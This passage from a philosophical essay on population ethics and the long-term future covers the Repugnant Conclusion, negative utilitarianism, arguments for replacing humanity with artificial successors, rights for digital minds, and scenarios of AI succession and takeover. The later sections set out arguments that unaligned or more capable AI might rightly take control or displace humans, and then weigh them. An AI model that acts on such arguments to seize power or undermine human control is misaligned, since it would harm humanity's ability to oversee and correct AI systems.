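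It follows that 20 billion people at 80 are no worse than 10 billion at 100. Many people think they are worse, and repeating the argument brings us closer to the world of muzak and potatoes. Anyone who rejects the argument must say either that the newcomers should never have existed or that the best-off people's loss matters more than the newcomers' greater gain.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* defends it by arguing that some versions don't seem repugnant. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement that implying the conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory, though Plant says many others still consider the total view a non-starter.

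Parfit preferred to say that numbers can't make up for certain losses. The people in the small world might have great music, deep friendships and scientific discoveries. He suggested that losing all these would make the world worse even if the sum of benefits were greater. *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016) develops this into the view that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of much less good ones, even though each extra modest life would improve the world by as much as the last.

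Whether we can accept this depends on what wellbeing consists of. A supporter of the objective list view can say that no amount of muzak is worth as much as love. Most hedonists can't say so, because if a day with a friend gives 100 units of pleasure and a day of muzak gives 1, then 101 people listening to muzak have more of the only thing that counts. (John Stuart Mill, who thought some pleasures higher than others in kind, is the famous exception.)

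In a future full of tiny, blissful brains, each brain would feel intense pleasure. Hedonists would count its life as excellent, so this isn't the Repugnant Conclusion in its usual form. But Parfit distinguished the quality of a life from the amount of wellbeing in it. A galaxy of hedonium could contain enormous amounts of wellbeing, as hedonists measure it, without any of the best things in life, which he thought greater numbers couldn't replace.

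The main difficulty for Parfit comes from the cases in between. Suppose each world in a long series has many more people than the last, with very slightly worse lives. If the final world is worse than the first, however many people it has, there must be a point where no increase in numbers makes up for a very slight loss in quality of life, which seems odd. Parfit replied that the value of such different things is imprecise. A career as a fairly successful writer may be no worse than a career as a doctor, which may be no worse than a career as a slightly more successful writer. Yet the less successful writer's career is worse than the more successful one's. A series of steps, none of them for the worse, can therefore end somewhere worse than it began. This makes the change gradual rather than sudden, but Parfit still has to deny that numbers can always make up for a small loss.

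### Whether anyone gains by being created

On all these views, adding a happy person can make the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson denied this in 1973, saying that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

Bramble (2023) argues in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* that if we don't create a happy person, she isn't deprived of anything, because she never exists. Creating her therefore makes her no better off than she would have been. If an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, then creating her doesn't improve the world, and neither does creating 10⁵⁸ people like her.

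This conflicts with a common reaction to extinction. The philosopher Larry Temkin imagined a pill that would give everyone alive a wonderful life of 120 years but cause humanity to go extinct afterwards. The pill would benefit everyone who took it, yet taking it seems terrible, and the obvious explanation is that so many good lives would never be lived.

Bramble offers two cases on the other side. In the first, people have reached a perfect society and have nothing left to discover or achieve. They are completely content and unanimously decide to have no more children. Bramble sees nothing to regret in this, although trillions of happy people will never live. In the second, you have a wand that could create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody will ever visit. Bramble thinks you do nothing bad if you put it down and get on with your day. He suggests that the extinction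 Temkin describes is sad rather than bad, like throwing away the treasured belongings of an old woman who has left no friends or relatives.

Neither case is conclusive. The perfect society has already achieved everything, so someone who thinks value approaches a ceiling could also find its ending acceptable. Most of us don't think people are obliged to do all the good they can, so not waving the wand might be permissible even if waving it would have made the universe far better.

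A stronger reply to Narveson uses Parfit's example of adding a group of innocent people whose lives are so terrible that they would kill themselves if their torturers let them. Almost everyone agrees that this makes the world worse. But these people wouldn't have been better off if they had never existed, because there would have been no one to be better off. So if that reasoning shows that creating happy people does no good, it also shows that creating tortured people does no harm.

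Many philosophers respond that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse, a view called the procreation asymmetry. One defence is that if we create a child who is tortured, she can complain that we created her, but if we don't create a happy child, there is no one to complain that we didn't. But a happy child we do create can be glad that we did, and it isn't obvious why only complaints should count.

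The asymmetry looks as though it makes extinction desirable. Among billions of future people some will be wretched, and if the happiness of the rest counts for nothing, the wretched ones seem to tip the balance. The philosopher John Broome found a complication, which Mogensen explains with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok:

- In the first outcome, only Afryea exists, with a wellbeing of 5.
- In the second, she still has 5 and Beom-seok also exists, with 1.
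- In the third, both of them have 4.

If adding Beom-seok is neutral, the second outcome is no worse than the first. The third is better than the second, since it has the same people, more total wellbeing and perfect equality. The third therefore can't be worse than the first, even though Afryea has lost a unit of wellbeing and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, is supposedly neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding a happy life can cancel out something bad. Happy future people might cancel out the misery of other future people in the same way, so extinction needn't be better.

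This also works in reverse, which is a problem for supporters of the asymmetry. If Afryea rises to 6 when Beom-seok arrives at 1, the same reasoning shows that the result need not be better than Afryea living alone at 5. Even if we had another reason to want humanity to continue, such as the value of finishing what earlier generations began, neutral happy lives might cancel that out too. Broome concludes that adding happy lives isn't neutral.

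If Narveson is right that it is no loss when flourishing conscious beings never exist, the priority claim is much weaker. Their existence can't then outweigh everything else at stake in the long-term future. Under the asymmetry, we would still have a strong reason not to fill the future with misery.

It is less clear whether we would have any reason to make future people happier. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born. Plant points out that if one policy leads to Angela being born and another leads to Bob, who would be happier, choosing the second policy benefits neither of them. A supporter of Narveson could reply that if somebody will be born either way, it is better for whoever is born to be happy. The quality of the future would then matter enormously even if its size didn't, but this reply gives up the idea that a better outcome must be better for someone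 in particular.

### Suffering that happiness can't make up for

A future full of conscious beings will probably contain suffering as well as joy. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, asks whether we should deflect an asteroid that would instantly end all life on Earth. He applies C. I. Lewis's test of living every life. He says he would not be eager to accept an offer from God to have every painful and pleasant experience that will occur if life continues.

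Crisp then simplifies the choice to immediate extinction or an hour of torture by electric shock followed by as much pleasure as you like. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for that hour. People who aren't in agony may underestimate it. The Argentine journalist Jacobo Timerman, who survived torture, thought the pain impossible to convey, and the Victorian writer Harriet Martineau found that she couldn't really remember her severe pains once they had gone. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good and that we should think about it much harder.

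If we can't grasp the worst pain, we presumably can't grasp pleasures that no brain has yet produced either. Lewis's test would require us to imagine both.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a similar conclusion without asking anyone to imagine torture in detail. Leaving out some technical assumptions, he argues from two premises:

1. However many good lives we add to the world, enough lives that are slightly worse than nothing would outweigh them.
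2. One sufficiently tortured life is worse than any number of lives that are slightly worse than nothing.

It follows that no number of good lives can outweigh that one tortured life. Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, but he finds both premises plausible and shows that denying either has consequences that are hard to accept.

Supporters of the total view deny the premise about torture. They must say that 10 trillion people at −1, with a total of −10¹³, are worse than 10 billion people in agony at −100, with a total of −10¹². This is the Repugnant Conclusion applied to bad lives, and many people find it equally hard to believe. Someone with a view like Parfit's could instead deny the other premise and say that the best lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. Mogensen applies this to broiler chickens, nearly nine billion of which were produced on American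 farms in 2007. If their lives are only slightly worse than nothing, which is much disputed, the best human lives might outweigh any number of them.

The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence always harms us. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless somebody exists to miss it. Never being born therefore has an advantage, since it avoids pain, and has no disadvantage. He concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious life.

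Mogensen finds a gap in this argument even if Benatar is right about pleasure and pain. Benatar says that a life in two halves, each with a wellbeing of 1 and no suffering, is no worse than never existing. Most people would say that a life whose first half is worth 5 and whose second half is worth −1 is better than that life, because the large pleasure more than makes up for the small pain. If so, this second life can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever worth going through some pain for the sake of a greater pleasure.

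### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

The most extreme view on which suffering takes priority is negative utilitarianism, according to which we should minimise suffering and happiness counts for little or nothing. It goes back to a remark by Karl Popper, who said that pain can't be outweighed by pleasure, though he later explained that he meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, argues against several versions:

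- If only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether a joyful utopia with no suffering declines into muzak and potatoes.
- If happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering, we should accept that decline to spare one person the prick of a rose thorn.
- If happiness can outweigh pinpricks but not agony, there must be a point at which a barely noticeable increase in suffering makes things infinitely worse.
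- If suffering simply counts for more, we may have to prevent people from improving their own lives. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. If suffering counts three times as much, the exchange makes the world worse by 5 while making each person better off by 5.

The rose thorn example is a very good objection to the view that no pain is ever worth it. The objection about tiny increases in suffering is weaker, because it resembles the objection to Parfit's view about the best things in life. If Parfit can appeal to imprecision to say that no amount of muzak is worth as much as love, Crisp can appeal to it to say that no amount of pleasure makes up for torture.

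The last objection works only against people who give suffering extra weight within a single life. Popper was especially opposed to outweighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Someone who shares that concern can accept people running for the bus to get to the theatre on time, and still object to a civilisation where everyone else's joy depends on a few people's agony.

Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) argues for giving priority to reducing suffering. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, he replies that Ord misrepresents both negative utilitarianism and Popper. Knutsson complains that Ord makes strong claims without enough caveats or references to people who disagree.

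The most famous objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to recommend destroying the world, since quickly killing all humans and other animals would prevent all later suffering. But in a reply to another critic, written for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding stresses that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against ordinary utilitarianism. This seems to be one of them, since an ordinary utilitarian might have to approve of killing us all to make room for super-beneficiaries. Both kinds of utilitarian could avoid this by accepting that killing people is wrong even when it leads to a better outcome, but then neither would be a strict utilitarian.

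### What people would do with the power to choose

If happiness can outweigh suffering, the value of a conscious future depends on how much of each it is likely to contain. Evidence about present lives is mixed. In international surveys that Mogensen cites, nearly 84% of people said they were very happy or quite happy, though Benatar thinks people exaggerate how happy they are. Farm animals greatly outnumber people in some countries, and experts disagree about whether the lives of broiler chickens are worth living.

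In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that as a civilisation gets better at achieving its aims, we should expect it to produce much more good than bad. People often pursue things they think are good, such as love, beauty and other people's happiness, for their own sake, and much more rarely pursue bad things for their own sake. Sadists exist, but most people who cause suffering do it for money, from fear or through indifference.

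This is a good reason to think a future devoted to producing as much misery as possible is much less likely than one devoted to producing happiness. It is less reassuring about unintended suffering. Farmers don't keep chickens in order to hurt them, and a future civilisation might run vast numbers of digital workers without noticing, or wanting to notice, that they were miserable. Better technology could help, but only if avoiding the suffering becomes cheap or people start to care about it. For example, people who can make cheap meat without chickens have little reason to keep chickens in sheds.

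How optimistic we should be also depends on how much weight we give suffering. Suppose MacAskill is broadly right and the future contains a trillion people with a welfare of 50, but also a billion with a welfare of −100, so that only about one person in a thousand has a terrible life. The table compares this future with an empty one, which is worth zero.

| View | Value of the populated future | An empty future would be |
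|---|---|---|
| Total view | 5 × 10¹³ − 10¹¹ = 4.99 × 10¹³ | An enormous loss |
| Critical level of 5 | About 4.49 × 10¹³ | An enormous loss |
| Happy lives add nothing, wretched lives count in full | −10¹¹ | A relief |
| The same, but neutrality is greedy | No single number | Not necessarily better |
| Wretched lives count 1,000 times as much | 5 × 10¹³ − 10¹⁴ = −5 × 10¹³ | A relief |
| No number of good lives outweighs one at −100 | Worse than zero | A relief |

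With a billion wretched people, the answer changes when the extra weight we give their lives passes 500. With only a million, the weight would have to pass 500,000. So someone who gives suffering a large but limited extra weight can still want a populated future if terrible lives become rare enough. But someone who thinks nothing makes up for a tortured life needs there to be none, which would be very hard to guarantee among Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives.

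People who would find an empty future a relief have no reason to fear Bostrom's Disneyland if its machines really feel nothing. They would value both futures at zero and prefer either to a galaxy where a trillion people flourish and a billion suffer.

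## Whether it matters that the conscious beings are human

On the total view, a trillion people with a wellbeing of 50 each are worth 5 × 10¹³, and a trillion robots with the same wellbeing would be worth just as much. The priority claim also doesn't require the flourishing conscious beings to be human. Its main rival is the view that we should care above all about humanity's continuation. The two views rarely conflict today because, as far as we know, only humans could fill a galaxy with flourishing lives. They would conflict if we could create conscious beings who lived better than we do.

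### The replacement argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should then let our own species die out. His argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love, joy and creativity.
2. We will be able to leave out many of the faults that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
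3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support humans would do more good if they supported artificial beings.
4. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations much better, we ought to make it, even if different individuals will then exist.

Shiller concludes that the "good and decent thing" for our species to do is to replace itself. He doesn't want anyone to die for this. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and accepts that people may have a right to have biological children.

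The argument doesn't assume hedonism. Someone who holds the objective list view can accept it too, because Shiller's artificial beings fall in love, write novels and wonder about the structure of reality.

Shiller defends the fourth premise by comparing it with a duty that most people already accept. It would be wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet, even if the people who suffered would never have existed otherwise. The wrong therefore can't be that we made them worse off. Shiller thinks it must be that we chose a lower level of wellbeing over a higher one, and we would do the same by refusing to create happier successors. But perhaps polluters do wrong because they violate the right of future people, whoever they turn out to be, to a habitable planet. That explanation doesn't extend to refusing to create happier successors, because nobody has a right that we step aside so that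 somebody happier can exist instead.

Shiller also answers three objections. If some hardship makes life deeper, we could give artificial beings the right amount, which is unlikely to be exactly the amount humans have. Curing human faults with medicine and genetics would probably be harder than designing new minds without them, and improved humans would still need food and space. Finally, even if humans make the world more diverse, designers could produce far more diversity, since humans all have much the same bodies and interests. Shiller adds that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

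Under this last suggestion, a million humans would use about a ten-thousandth of the resources that ten billion use, so removing them as well would free almost nothing. Anyone who accepts the four premises therefore has a strong reason to give artificial beings most of our resources, but hardly any reason to want humanity to die out completely.

### Successors we didn't fully choose

Shiller assumes that we could decide what our successors were like. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems try to do what people want), considered the case where we couldn't. He called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than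 0.9.

Christiano was very unsure how many unaligned AIs would qualify. When he forced himself to guess, he estimated that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection could move his estimate to 0% or above 90%.

Christiano warned against the temptation to confuse an AI whose preferences are good with an AI that can suffer and so deserves our concern. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an online response to his essay, lists this distinction among his main claims. It would be wrong to torment a conscious AI that wanted to cover the universe with paperclips, but that's no reason to let it do so. Christiano suggested that we could compare future AI systems to corporations just as well as to our children, as people often do, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading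 through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. He also worried that companies would build systems to seem sympathetic, so that anybody who doubted them would look like a monster.

Still, Christiano believed that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose we simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation much like ours, then give that civilisation control of our world. It came from the same kind of process as we did, so by the golden rule we should perhaps treat it as we would want such a civilisation to treat us. If every civilisation did this instead of taking the 10% risk of extinction, each would give up its world and inherit another's. Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement, so we would first test the simulated people and hand control only to those who would have done the same for others. Christiano admitted that the plan was hideously impractical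 and "completely insane", but he used it to argue that moral value probably doesn't depend on the details of our history.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that low estimates of the value of unaligned AIs often rely on a stereotype of a paperclip maximiser or a mind with random, alien preferences, whereas real systems might be quite different. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is sure the value would be near zero, but it isn't a reason to expect a high value. Christiano himself advised building aligned AI if at all possible, because people who keep control can still hand it over later, after more thought.

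### A better outcome and a wrong way to reach it

Even if Shiller is right that a world of artificial beings would be better than ours, it doesn't follow that anyone may bring it about. We can believe that the world would be better if a family of five had the large house where a widower lives alone, and still think it wrong to evict him. Similarly, a person can rank the artificial future above the human one while holding that displacing living people to achieve it would wrong them.

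Shiller rules out force, but it is hard to see how a whole species could agree to die out. If only 1% of ten billion people insisted on having children, there would still be 100 million humans. In practice, a small group might build powerful successors without asking the rest of us. Even someone who would welcome a voluntary replacement can object to that. A strict consequentialist can distinguish voluntary from imposed replacement only by pointing to the bad effects of using force.

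The distinction also applies in reverse. A couple who decide not to have children do nothing wrong, even if everyone making the same decision would be very bad.

But the objection about displacement only protects people who are alive or who will exist anyway. If everybody freely chose artificial children and humanity ended peacefully, nobody would have a complaint. Anyone who thinks that something terrible would still have happened must reject Shiller's ranking, or at least add something to it. Bernard Williams, Samuel Scheffler, Johann Frick and G. A. Cohen suggest four ways to do this. To see how much each of their views demands, imagine three kinds of successor, all of them conscious and all with better lives than ours:

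- Uploads are digital copies of human minds, and they keep our languages, families and jokes.
- Heirs are artificial minds that we bring up ourselves. They think and feel very differently from us, but they know our history and carry on our science and art.
- Strangers are minds that engineers designed purely to have excellent lives. They know nothing about us and wouldn't be interested.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

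Many philosophers compare favouring humans over other beings to racism. Williams, a British moral philosopher, rejected the comparison in "The Human Prejudice". He accused these philosophers of trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe", according to his own description of his lecture, quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*.

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains Williams's argument. Critics like Peter Singer say that the ability to feel or reason matters and that being human is irrelevant. Williams asked why those abilities should matter. If they matter because they matter to us, then so does being human. If they are *simply better*, somebody has to explain what this means when the universe itself doesn't value anything. Racists usually invent further reasons for their attitudes, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "It's a human being"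 seems to work as a reason by itself. Williams thought that an attempt to justify it would probably appeal to something no more basic.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied that we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not we disapprove of it. Grau answered that if such reasons exist, humans could also have one to care about humanity. That may be so, but the case for relieving pain looks stronger, because someone with a toothache seems to learn that it is bad from the feeling itself, and nobody learns that the human species is important that way.

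Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's experiences and judges the world from outside. If such an observer took on all the world's suffering, he wrote, the experience would be an unendurable nightmare, and anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Savulescu and Singer both objected that he had left out the pleasures. Grau thinks the pleasures would be little consolation to anybody in such torment. He may be right, but that is a fact about how much a humanlike mind can bear, and a world could be worth having even if nobody could stand to feel all of it at once.

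In Williams's best-known example, aliens who are wiser and better than us conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. Williams thought that people who reject the human prejudice would have trouble explaining why they shouldn't collaborate with the aliens. Those who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, which he compared to a people's loyalty to its culture, though he knew how much violence and lying such loyalties have inspired. Singer accepted that if a fair and well-informed judge found that only removing us would avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should side with the judge. Savulescu said that self-interest could justify resisting, but Grau thinks this changes the subject, because Williams was asking about morality.

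Loyalty is a good reason to fight the aliens, but a weaker reason to reject Shiller's proposal. A woman can be completely loyal to her family without having children to continue it. To object to a peaceful end, Williams's supporters would also need to claim that loyalty to humanity includes keeping it going.

It's also less clear than it seems who counts as human. Savulescu imagined discovering that half the people on Earth are made of silicon, and thought we wouldn't care. Grau agrees, but says this is because "human" in the sense that matters is an everyday concept, not a genetic one, so the silicon people would be human too. Uploads could presumably qualify in the same way. Heirs might qualify if we came to think of them as some of us, but strangers wouldn't.

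### Scheffler on the people who come after us

Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct. The main difference from extinction seems to be that other people will survive them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler tried to explain why this matters so much to us. He borrowed an example from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Nobody dies early, yet Scheffler expected many people to lose interest in what they were doing. If nobody would be alive afterwards, starting a long search for a cancer cure would seem pointless, and perhaps even writing novels or taking part in traditions would too.

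If Scheffler is right, Shiller can't assume that dying out would do us little harm. The last generations might live in comfort and still find that much of what they cared about had lost its point.

But artificial successors could solve this problem. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that they could give us a "collective afterlife", meaning that humanlike lives continue after we die. Uploads would serve this purpose very well, and heirs would serve it for many projects, though a cancer researcher gains little from heirs who can't get cancer. Strangers would be almost useless for it, however wonderful their lives were. So on Scheffler's view, we should want successors who care about what we did, whether or not they look like us.

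Partial reasons depend on who we are and what we happen to be working on. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species are all partial, and come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons to prolong it, but he expects these eventually to favour ending it sooner instead. Our descendants could then face a tragic choice between their duties to one another and an impartial duty to let the species end.

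### Frick and Cohen on keeping what is valuable

Frick thinks that humanity has final value, as a great work of art or a wonder of nature might, and that the right response to such things is to preserve them. A person could want humanity to survive without believing that every additional happy life makes the world better, just as they could value the Grand Canyon without wanting as many canyons as possible. Frick's view therefore gives people who share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people a reason to fear extinction.

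It is harder to say what counts as humanity's survival. *‘Humanity’* discusses Frick's imagined case of humans continuing as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that earlier ones existed. Frick says that the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost". If so, human biology isn't enough. Successors we created who read Homer and remember us might preserve more of what Frick values than biological humans who have forgotten everything. Uploaded human minds would preserve still more. Beings with no connection to us would preserve none of it, though a small community of humans living alongside them could.

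A supporter of replacement can agree that humanity has final value but reply that an artificial civilisation would have more of it. One answer comes from *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011), which defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Cohen thought that if you would happily swap a fine statue for a slightly finer one, you never valued the statue itself, only the amount of value in it.

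Cohen gave three grounds for the bias, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains his essay. We can value a thing because of our relationship to it, as you might value your grandmother's chipped teapot. We can also value it as the particular thing it is. And we should accept some things as given, without trying to reshape them. All three grounds could apply to humanity. Individual humans will die whatever we do, so we would have to conserve humanity as a whole.

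Cohen's bias can be outweighed. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity is worth 100 and that we should double this weight because humanity already exists. We should then refuse to replace it with a civilisation worth 150, but not with one worth 100,000. Shiller could accept a bias of that size and his argument would still succeed if artificial lives were good enough, so Cohen's supporters need a very strong bias to resist it.

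In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's examples without any bias, by counting a thing's history as part of what makes it valuable. An old cathedral might then be better than a prettier new one. On this account, humanity's long past would add to the value of a human future. Sass also accepts that we may have a stronger reason to preserve historic things than to create more of them, which is closer to Cohen's view.

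Cohen's view can allow great changes if they happen gradually. A town can replace every building over a thousand years and still be the same town, but a developer who flattens it and builds a finer one next door hasn't preserved it. Humans who slowly altered themselves, or who became uploads one by one, might therefore satisfy Cohen even if they ended up extremely strange. Heirs would continue our culture but replace our species, so they would satisfy him only in part, and strangers wouldn't satisfy him at all. His bias also favours whatever already exists, so it would protect an established civilisation of digital minds from replacement too.

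### Votes for digital minds

Humans and digital minds might share a world for a long time before anyone had to choose between them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a dilemma about what rights digital minds should have in such a world. A civilisation that gives them too few rights may waste or wrong most of the minds that exist, but if it gives them full voting rights, they may take control.

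The dilemma arises because digital minds could greatly outnumber humans. If there were ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds, and each had one vote, humans would have about 1% of the votes. A digital candidate could also try to win a majority by copying her supporters the night before an election. If digital minds had no rights, about 99% of the population would have no legal protection, and if those minds were conscious, this could be one of the largest injustices in history.

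Christiano's distinction between caring about an AI and approving of its choices suggests a compromise. A society could ban the torture, deletion and overwork of digital minds but not let them vote. This would protect them only as long as the voters stayed kind, and history gives plenty of reasons not to rely on the kindness of a ruling minority. A society could instead reserve half the seats in its parliament for humans. A human vote would then count a hundred times as much as a digital one, which is hard to defend if the digital citizens think and feel as we do. A state could also limit how many digital minds people create, but a supporter of the total view will regard the missing lives as a loss.

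The conflict could begin well before digital minds outnumber us. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. We would normally think it wrong to confine an innocent person or alter her desires so that she served us, but similar measures might keep a powerful AI safe. One way to avoid this conflict is not to create AI systems that deserve moral consideration until we know how to treat them.

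### The argument over AI succession

Some people think that replacement will happen whether or not we want it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a method of training AI by reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody can make decisions for humanity as a whole, that researchers will discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that we could choose to regard these successors as our offspring and be proud of them.

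Even if all four steps are right, they are about who will have power, not whether the result will be good. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a good result, since usurpers have often been cleverer than the people they overthrew. Sutton's comparison with offspring also needs the support that Christiano thought was missing, because the most intelligent beings might resemble an automated corporation more than a child.

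Dickens's case for Welfareans, also from 2025, doesn't depend on any forecast. Sutton expects artificial beings to win because they are more capable, whereas Dickens wants beings with the greatest wellbeing, who might be helpless. A person could easily support one kind of succession and dread the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the leading critics of handing the world to AI, would welcome galaxies full of beings who look nothing like us, provided that those beings care about one another and have fun. They object to AI succession because they think the AI systems we are likely to build wouldn't be like that and wouldn't make such beings. They disagree with Sutton mostly about what the successors would be like, while a follower of Williams or Cohen might object even to delightful successors. MacAskill's Saturation View (2026) supports a mixed future, because a future with only humanlike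 lives and a future with none would each lose some variety.

*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter on the Effective Altruism Forum to a future AI, argues that the AI should keep humans. It concedes that the AI might find strong arguments, neutral between persons and materials, for why humans should give way. But a being about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more, and may later discover reasons to want biological life that it can't yet foresee. Christiano gave humans similar advice about keeping control. Destroying humans would be hard to reverse, as would giving an AI the power to do it, whereas leaving humans one planet would mean giving up almost nothing out of 20 billion galaxies.

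## Whether consciousness would last if nobody chose it

Shiller stipulates that his artificial children are conscious, and likewise the uploads, heirs and strangers who might come after us. A real civilisation would have no guarantee that its successors were conscious. Over millions of years its members would build new minds and alter their own many times, and consciousness would have to survive every change. It could disappear without anyone deciding that it should, either because it took too many resources or because whoever was in charge had no interest in it.

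### Minds that compete

In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom challenged the comforting idea that evolution leads to better and better forms of life. It has led from microbes to people so far, but natural selection favours whatever reproduces most, which needn't be anything we would value. His main worry was about uploads in an unregulated economy:

1. People can copy an upload very quickly, and they can edit the copies.
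2. Uploads that earn more can pay for more hardware, and so for more copies of themselves.
3. Any activity that costs more than it earns leaves less money for copying.
4. Minds that have dropped all such activities will therefore come to make up almost the whole population.

If this is right, consciousness will last only if it pays for itself or somebody protects it.

Consciousness could die out even if it were only a small disadvantage. Suppose there are equal numbers of conscious and unconscious minds, and the conscious ones multiply 1% less in each round of copying because they take slightly more resources to run. After 1,000 rounds, there will be about 23,000 unconscious minds for every conscious one. If each round takes a month, this will take about 83 years.

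In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads give up joking, dancing, playing with their children and everything else except work, because rivals who skip these things get more done. These uploads might still be conscious, but they wouldn't have much to enjoy. In his other scenario, each mind replaces its own faculties with cheaper standard parts. It buys a module for arithmetic, then one for language, then one for planning, until the collection of modules is no longer conscious. Each purchase saves money, and nobody may notice when the conscious person is lost.

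Bostrom also considered a more hopeful possibility. Joking and dancing may have evolved partly because they show other people how clever and healthy we are. If uploads also needed to impress one another, having fun might still give them an advantage. But an upload could let an inspector test its abilities instead, which would probably take fewer resources than keeping a sense of humour.

Bostrom's remedy was global coordination. People who value conscious minds could subsidise them out of their own earnings, but the donors would then grow more slowly than anyone who gave nothing, so the subsidy would have to be compulsory and apply everywhere. He thought that this might require a "singleton", a world order with a single authority at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI. In the example of the 1% disadvantage, a tax on unconscious minds that offset the 1% would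 keep the two populations level.

### What competition might leave behind

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the argument further in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). Robin Hanson had argued that an economy of competing uploaded minds needn't be so bad. Alexander replied that brutal competition, combined with the power to edit minds, is bound to remove love, family, art and hobbies, because none of them is the most productive use of anyone's time. Agents might occasionally turn down a profit on principle, but they would soon die out, so the only real freedom would be to pick the best option or perish.

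In the version he found most vivid, the agents are tiny, extremely fast and act almost entirely on reflex. Someone who captured a metre-wide sphere of this economy might mistake the agents' behaviour for an odd kind of physics.

Alexander saw a faint hope in this. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, some patterns can copy themselves. He thought the booms and slumps of a tiny, fast-moving economy might also contain such patterns. These might evolve and eventually think, without the agents underneath knowing they were part of anything. He admitted that this part of his essay was "total crackpottery". The hope also depends on consciousness arising in patterns of trade between unconscious agents, and the new creatures could later fall into the same trap.

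There are also more ordinary reasons for hope. If conscious owners keep control of unconscious workers, those workers are just machines, and their lack of consciousness is no more a loss than a washing machine's. The danger comes when unconscious minds own property, copy themselves and settle galaxies on their own account. Even then, a government wouldn't have to catch every one of them. If unconscious minds made up 1% of the population and had a 1% advantage per round, they would take about 70 rounds to reach 2%, which would leave time to notice and act. But if dropping consciousness halved the cost of a mind, so that unconscious minds doubled relative to conscious ones each round, they would go from 1% to a majority in seven rounds.

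This assumes that people can recognise the step at which consciousness is lost. If consciousness fades gradually, as in the scenario with the modules, people may never agree on which purchase to forbid. And if no test can detect consciousness, a law meant to protect it may instead protect whatever most resembles it from the outside.

### Whether good values can keep up

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the character of the AI company Anthropic's model Claude, discusses Bostrom's worry in a podcast interview, Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*. He is nearly certain that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but points out that human values might still compete. A family might own unconscious machines that work, trade and fight for it, and the family could spend the proceeds on happy lives. The universe could then still contain conscious beings even if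 its most efficient workers felt nothing.

For this to work, the family has to keep its share of the resources. It can copy the methods of its most ruthless rival and differ only in how it uses the resources it wins. Carlsmith thinks two things could still go wrong. One is an arms race in which everyone spends so much on competing that little is left for anything good. He is fairly optimistic about avoiding this, because everyone would prefer to stop and a more advanced civilisation should be better at making agreements.

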